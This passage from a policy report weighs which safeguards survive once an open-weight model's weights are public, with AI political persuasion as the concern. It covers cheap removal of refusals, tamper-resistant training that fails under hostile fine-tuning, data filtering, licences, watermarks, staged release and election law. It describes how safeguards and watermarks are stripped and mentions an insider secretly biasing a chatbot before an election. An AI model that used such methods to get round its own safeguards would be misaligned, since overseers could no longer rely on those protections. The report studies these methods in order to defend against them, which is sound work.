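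Finally, a developer could choose the threshold after seeing the result. METR asked OpenAI what would have counted as "high" for gpt-oss. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Hackenburg and colleagues registered their studies publicly in advance. A developer could do the same for a release test by publishing the threshold, issues, instructions and number of participants before the trial begins.

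## Which safeguards survive once the weights are public

Few technical safeguards survive the release of a model's weights, and those that do offer little protection against persuasion. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data lasts longest, but it does little here because it works on narrow bodies of facts, and persuasion draws on general knowledge and good writing. Licences and hosting rules mainly restrain companies with a reputation to protect. The most dependable rules apply to campaigns, telephone carriers and platforms regardless of which model someone used, although they miss many foreign and anonymous operators.

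### Refusals

A developer teaches a model to refuse certain requests by rewarding it for declining them during post-training. Once the weights are public, only the person running the model decides whether that behaviour stays. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models and found that people can cheaply remove the refusals from each one while largely preserving its abilities.

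Even models that nobody has altered fail to refuse some harmful requests. *The Safety Divide*, a report by ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open models with ten prompts. It reports that none of them refused a prompt built on an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Closed models were not reliably better. GPT-5 produced harmful content in 26% of its answers, compared with 5% for the open model Llama-3.1. These percentages are rough because the scoring relied partly on keywords. Models also rarely refuse requests for ordinary political persuasion.

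### Training that resists tampering

Developers could in principle make the weights themselves resist alteration. Some methods try to make harmful retraining slow or ineffective. Others, known as unlearning, try to erase a dangerous ability so that removing the model's refusals would not expose it. Either would suit an open model well because neither requires anyone to monitor users.

So far the results are poor. Casper and colleagues report that researchers often claim new defences can resist thousands of examples of hostile training, but that the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps (small updates to the weights) in independent tests. Methods that last longer tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges developers to invest in such safeguards and calls one of them, Tampering Attack Resistance, promising but early-stage. *Deep Ignorance*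 (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left that method out of its comparison, partly because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

A November 2026 test was no more encouraging. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026), who work at the AI company Reflection, looked for a way to remove one ability from a finished model. The method had to leave similar abilities intact and survive an attack. They tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, using harmless skills, such as programming in Perl, as stand-ins for dangerous ones. No method met all their requirements.

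When the researchers edited a single layer of the model (one stage in its chain of calculations), all five attempts weakened its Perl without too much damage to two other programming languages, Python and Bash. But after training on just eight examples, every edited model regained at least half of what it had lost. When the researchers edited all the layers, three attempts in one set of five damaged the model's Bash before removing enough Perl. They tried to protect Bash in five more attempts, but all five still damaged it before removing enough Perl.

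Persuasion is harder to isolate than Perl or Bash, which are separate languages. The abilities closest to persuasion are explaining, summarising and answering objections, which people want from any chatbot, so an edit that damaged them would ruin the product.

Publishing a model can also undo an edit by accident. Developers often release weights in a less precise number format than they use in training, and rounding erases any change smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight's value. In some early runs, the edit's measured effect was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies than in the versions still in training. A developer that tests only the training version could therefore overestimate how much the edit removed.

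*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) presents a method with a different aim, stopping a released model from learning a chosen ability later. Even a perfect version would not block the method that made open models most persuasive in the *Science* study, because that method uses a persuasion reward model to pick among replies and never changes the persuading model's weights.

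### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep a model from gaining an ability by removing text on a dangerous subject before the first training run. An attacker then has to train the model on that subject instead of restoring a suppressed ability.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology relevant to biological threats out of training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The simplest filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. A more selective version used a second program to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the missing subject, more than ten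 times as many as the best safeguards added after training.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. The researchers removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless test case. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored around chance on medical exam questions and was not noticeably worse in other subjects. These models are tiny by current standards, though, and Casper and colleagues note that one attempt at filtering did not work for gpt-oss.

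Casper and colleagues also point out that even thousands of steps of hostile training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding training material may be the bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues took their biology material from a wider collection of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble.

### Why persuasion is harder to filter than weapons knowledge

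The biology filter works because the dangerous knowledge is precise and appears in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such knowledge with propensities, general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. They found that models other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering can durably remove precise knowledge but not propensities.

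Persuasion is partly a tendency and partly a skill, and neither depends on a narrow set of facts that a developer could filter out of the training data. To make a model that could not argue for reopening the local hospital, a developer would have to remove everything about waiting times, travel distances and health budgets, along with newspaper columns, court judgments, parliamentary debates and school essays, since all of these show how to support a conclusion. A model trained without such text would be of little use to anyone. Persuasive text is also harder for a filter to recognise than the name of a virus. The statement that patients now travel 40 minutes for emergency care could come from a campaign leaflet or an impartial report, and no word in it is persuasive by itself.

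Facts filtered out of a model's training data are also easy to put back. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. Someone trying to make a poison must first find that information, whereas a campaign only needs its own briefing papers. The cost of training data is also a weaker barrier in politics, because political arguments are plentiful on the public internet, and users of one Reddit forum mark the replies that changed their minds.

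A developer can leave out special training in persuasion. It can also keep private any persuasion reward model it has built, which would at least deter people who cannot afford to build their own.

### Training a model to be accurate

Developers could instead train the model to be truthful without reducing its persuasive skill. Costello and colleagues' results give this some support, since an instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in conspiracy belief by about two-thirds.

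Light training can change how a model handles politics. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts to treat opposing political subjects alike. For example, a model asked to criticise socialism and then capitalism should be equally willing and equally harsh. An AI judge's score for even-handed tone rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for giving substantive help rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% and 76.3% on the same measures.

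If training on 1,000 prompts can make a model more even-handed, someone with the weights could probably make it one-sided with similar effort. Truthfulness is likely to be just as easy to remove, because it is a propensity, like refusing. This is an inference from how refusals behave, and a direct test would be valuable. A developer could train a model for accuracy, fine-tune a copy to mislead, and count the examples needed.

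A model's factual knowledge should be more likely to survive retraining than its habit of telling the truth. Retraining a model to give false waiting times will not necessarily erase the correct ones it has learned. But this knowledge does not ensure truthful answers, and it provides more facts to choose from for a one-sided argument.

Accuracy training is still worth doing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. A mayor's campaign that downloads a model to answer questions about the hospital wants correct figures and has no reason to undo the training. The training would protect voters from that campaign's carelessness but not from someone who wants to mislead them, so it is a poor reason to publish a model that a developer would otherwise withhold.

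### What open licences say about politics

Most open licences do not restrict political use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. About 61% had permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow nearly any use. Only 21% had documentation that mentioned an acceptable use policy. A developer that wants its licence to count as open source cannot ban campaigning, because the standard definition of open source forbids discrimination between fields of use.

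The table shows how four model families differ.

| Model | Licence | Restrictions relevant to politics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | Meta's own, with a use policy | Bans disinformation, impersonation, fake engagement and passing off output as human; does not ban campaigning |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0 | A separate usage policy |
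| Qwen (Alibaba) | Mostly Apache 2.0 | A usage policy that neither the licence nor the model's documentation mentions |

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* lets a candidate use the model to argue for reopening the hospital but bars opponents from using it to pose as worried residents. This distinction is sensible because it separates persuasion from deception and permits ordinary campaigning.

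Meta has since dropped such terms for at least one model. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model designed to run on people's own machines, under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the change as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Businesses and hobbyists have good reason to prefer the simpler licence, but it no longer bans posing as a human, and the model is small enough for a covert group to run.

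### Whether anyone could enforce a licence

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* and Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* make the use policy part of the agreement. A policy published separately is much weaker. Chae and colleagues explain that American courts are sceptical of terms a user could have missed, and that Apache 2.0 already grants such broad rights that a separate policy may have no legal effect. Model weights might not qualify for copyright, which requires a human author. If they don't, a developer would have to rely on contract law and show that the user had agreed to the terms.

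Restrictions also disappear as people pass models on. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, audited 1.6 million models and the software built on them. When a model went into an application, the application's licence dropped the model's restrictive terms 35.5% of the time. A campaign that buys such an application may never learn that the restrictions existed.

There seems to be no public case of a developer taking action against someone for the political use of an open model. OpenAI banned the maker of the Dean Phillips chatbot by closing an account, but that chatbot used a closed model. With open models, developers mostly wait for complaints. Meta provides an email address for reporting violations of the Llama policy, and OpenAI provides a form for reporting gpt-oss content that people think breaks its rules. Even for closed models, enforcement has been hard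 to judge from outside. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies.

Meta's licence would give it little power over a foreign user such as the CopyCop network, which apparently ran altered versions of Llama 3 to fill fake news sites. That use plainly breaks Meta's ban on disinformation. Meta could declare the licence void, but the copies would keep working. It could sue, but an American judgment would have little effect on operators in Moscow who reportedly have support from Russian military intelligence, and if a user were anonymous, Meta would not know whom to sue. Its most practical option would be to remove the network's accounts from Facebook and Instagram, which it could do without a licence.

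A licence is more useful against a company that sells AI texting services to campaigns. It has customers and money to lose, and journalists can name it. A term requiring it to identify its chatbots as AI might well change its behaviour without a lawsuit.

### Watermarks and tracing

Watermarks might help outsiders identify text generated by a downloaded model. Some systems favour certain words in a pattern that a detector can find but readers cannot see. If the watermark depends on the software that generates the text, the person running the model can switch it off. Other methods build the mark into the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning, compressing or merging a model can make current marks undetectable. Marks are also harder to detect in short messages, such as campaign texts, because there are few words in which to find a statistical pattern.

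Researchers can also try to trace where a model came from by comparing its weights with those of known models. This could help a developer prove that a company had breached the developer's licence by building a product on its model. But the comparison normally requires a copy of the suspect weights, and a covert operator has no reason to share them. Tracing the origins of every model on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance methods in the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025.

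Even a perfect watermark would only reveal that a machine wrote something. It would help a platform find fake accounts posing as residents in a debate about a hospital, but it would not stop a chatbot that openly says it is an AI from persuading people.

### Removal from hosting sites

Hugging Face can delete a model's page, and a company that runs models for others can cut off access, as Google did when it removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. eWeek's *Google Pulls Gemma AI After Defamation Claim* reports that Google said non-developers had been misusing the model there. The removal stopped casual users from asking Gemma questions on the site but did not affect anyone who already had the weights.

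Removal works best against very large models such as Kimi K3, which few people can run without renting hardware or using a hosting company. Even then, every host would have to cooperate, and they operate in different countries. Removal works worst against small models, the kind that suits covert groups. Sites also struggle to keep up with altered copies. Petropoulos and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its guardrails appeared after its release.

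### Staged release

Staged release needs no cooperation from users, because the developer applies it before giving up control. The developer typically offers the model through its own service first and publishes the weights later. Before publishing them, it can test how well the model persuades people, watch for customers who build deceptive campaigns, and give platforms samples of the model's writing.

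A dozen days, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, is enough to spot obvious misuse, but patient operators can behave well until the weights arrive.

The order of release matters as well. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* reports that Meta published the small Muse Glimmer in August 2026, with an open version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2 still to come. The small model may be more useful for covert persuasion, so a developer should test it just as carefully, even though releasing it first is a natural precaution if danger grows with general ability.

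Casper and colleagues discuss ways to give users partial access to a model's weights. A developer could publish most of the layers and keep the rest on its own servers, so that nobody could run the whole model without permission. But attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and sending data back and forth slows the model down. A developer could also encrypt the weights in a form that still allows computation, but current methods handle only tens of millions of parameters. Both approaches delay an open release, and their protection ends when the full weights are published.

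### Advertising, election and telephone law

Election law can restrain a campaign whichever model it uses. Regulation 2024/900, the EU's law on political advertising, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Political advertisements must be labelled, with details of who paid, how much, and which vote they concern. The law also limits the use of personal data for targeting and bars most sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote. Fines can reach 6% of annual income or turnover.

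The EU's political advertising law had its largest early effect without a fine, when Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU instead of complying. European campaigns therefore lost the channel that Chen and colleagues used to recruit people for their chatbot, which probably restricts AI persuasion more than a label would. But the law doesn't cover unpaid opinions that people express in a personal capacity, and unpaid posts from fake residents look the same as these until someone exposes them.

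More than half of US states have laws on AI in election messages. Most of these laws require labels on fake images, audio or video of candidates, or ban deceptive ones shortly before an election. They rarely cover a chatbot's written arguments, and they are vulnerable to legal challenge. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws, one because it conflicted with the federal protection for platforms that host other people's posts, and the other because it violated the First Amendment.

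An older California law fits chatbots better. Since 2019 it has been illegal there to use an online bot to influence a vote while deliberately misleading people about whether it is a bot. Disclosure is a complete defence, so the law doesn't restrict persuasion by bots that are disclosed. The EU's AI Act has similarly required, since August 2026, that chatbots be designed so that people know they are dealing with AI. With a downloaded model, that duty falls on whoever builds the chatbot, not on the developer who published the weights.

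The clearest enforcement case comes from New Hampshire. Two days before the state's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote. Investigators traced the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Kramer $6 million for disguising where the calls came from, and Lingo Telecom, which carried them, paid $1 million. A jury acquitted Kramer of state criminal charges in June 2025.

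The investigators traced the calls through telephone companies' records, so they did not need an AI company's logs. They could have traced the calls just as well if an open model had produced the voice. However, the case involved a fake recording, not a chatbot that argued with voters.

In February 2024, the month after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC ruled that AI voices count as artificial voices under a 1991 law, so callers generally need consent. A campaign would therefore need consent to make calls like those in the *PNAS* study. The ruling does not cover text messages. A separate rule covers automated texting, but since a 2021 Supreme Court decision it has applied to few systems that text people from an existing list. Neither rule covers most of the AI texting agents that campaigns used in 2026.

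### Takedowns and whom the rules miss

Platforms can remove a covert network without knowing which model it used, because they look for false identities and accounts that act together. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes sharing such signals with other companies, governments and law enforcement. Governments can also put pressure on platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because its public archive of advertisements did not meet the law's requirements.

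The table gives a rough judgement of how well each kind of rule reaches the three actors described earlier.

| Rule | Registered campaign | Foreign influence operation | Small anonymous group |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU advertising law | Strong | Makes buying advertisements harder, but misses fake personal accounts | Weak unless it buys advertisements |
| US state laws on AI in elections | Strong for fake images and voices, weak for text | Almost none | Weak unless someone identifies the group |
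| FCC rules on AI voices | Strong | Carriers can block the calls, but the callers are out of reach | Moderate, because carriers keep records |
| Account takedowns | Rarely relevant | Disruptive, but operators can open new accounts | Moderate on large platforms, weak in private groups |

The rules are strongest against registered campaigns, which have the most to lose from breaking them. A foreign operation may lose its accounts, but its staff will seldom end up in court. A small domestic group could be taken to court, but a dozen people with a laptop may never attract attention.

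These rules also largely fail to cover the owner of a popular chatbot. If an insider secretly biased its answers before an election, there might be no advertisement, telephone call or fake account for a regulator to find. The EU's rules on systemic risk could apply to the company behind such a model, but American election law barely addresses this situation.
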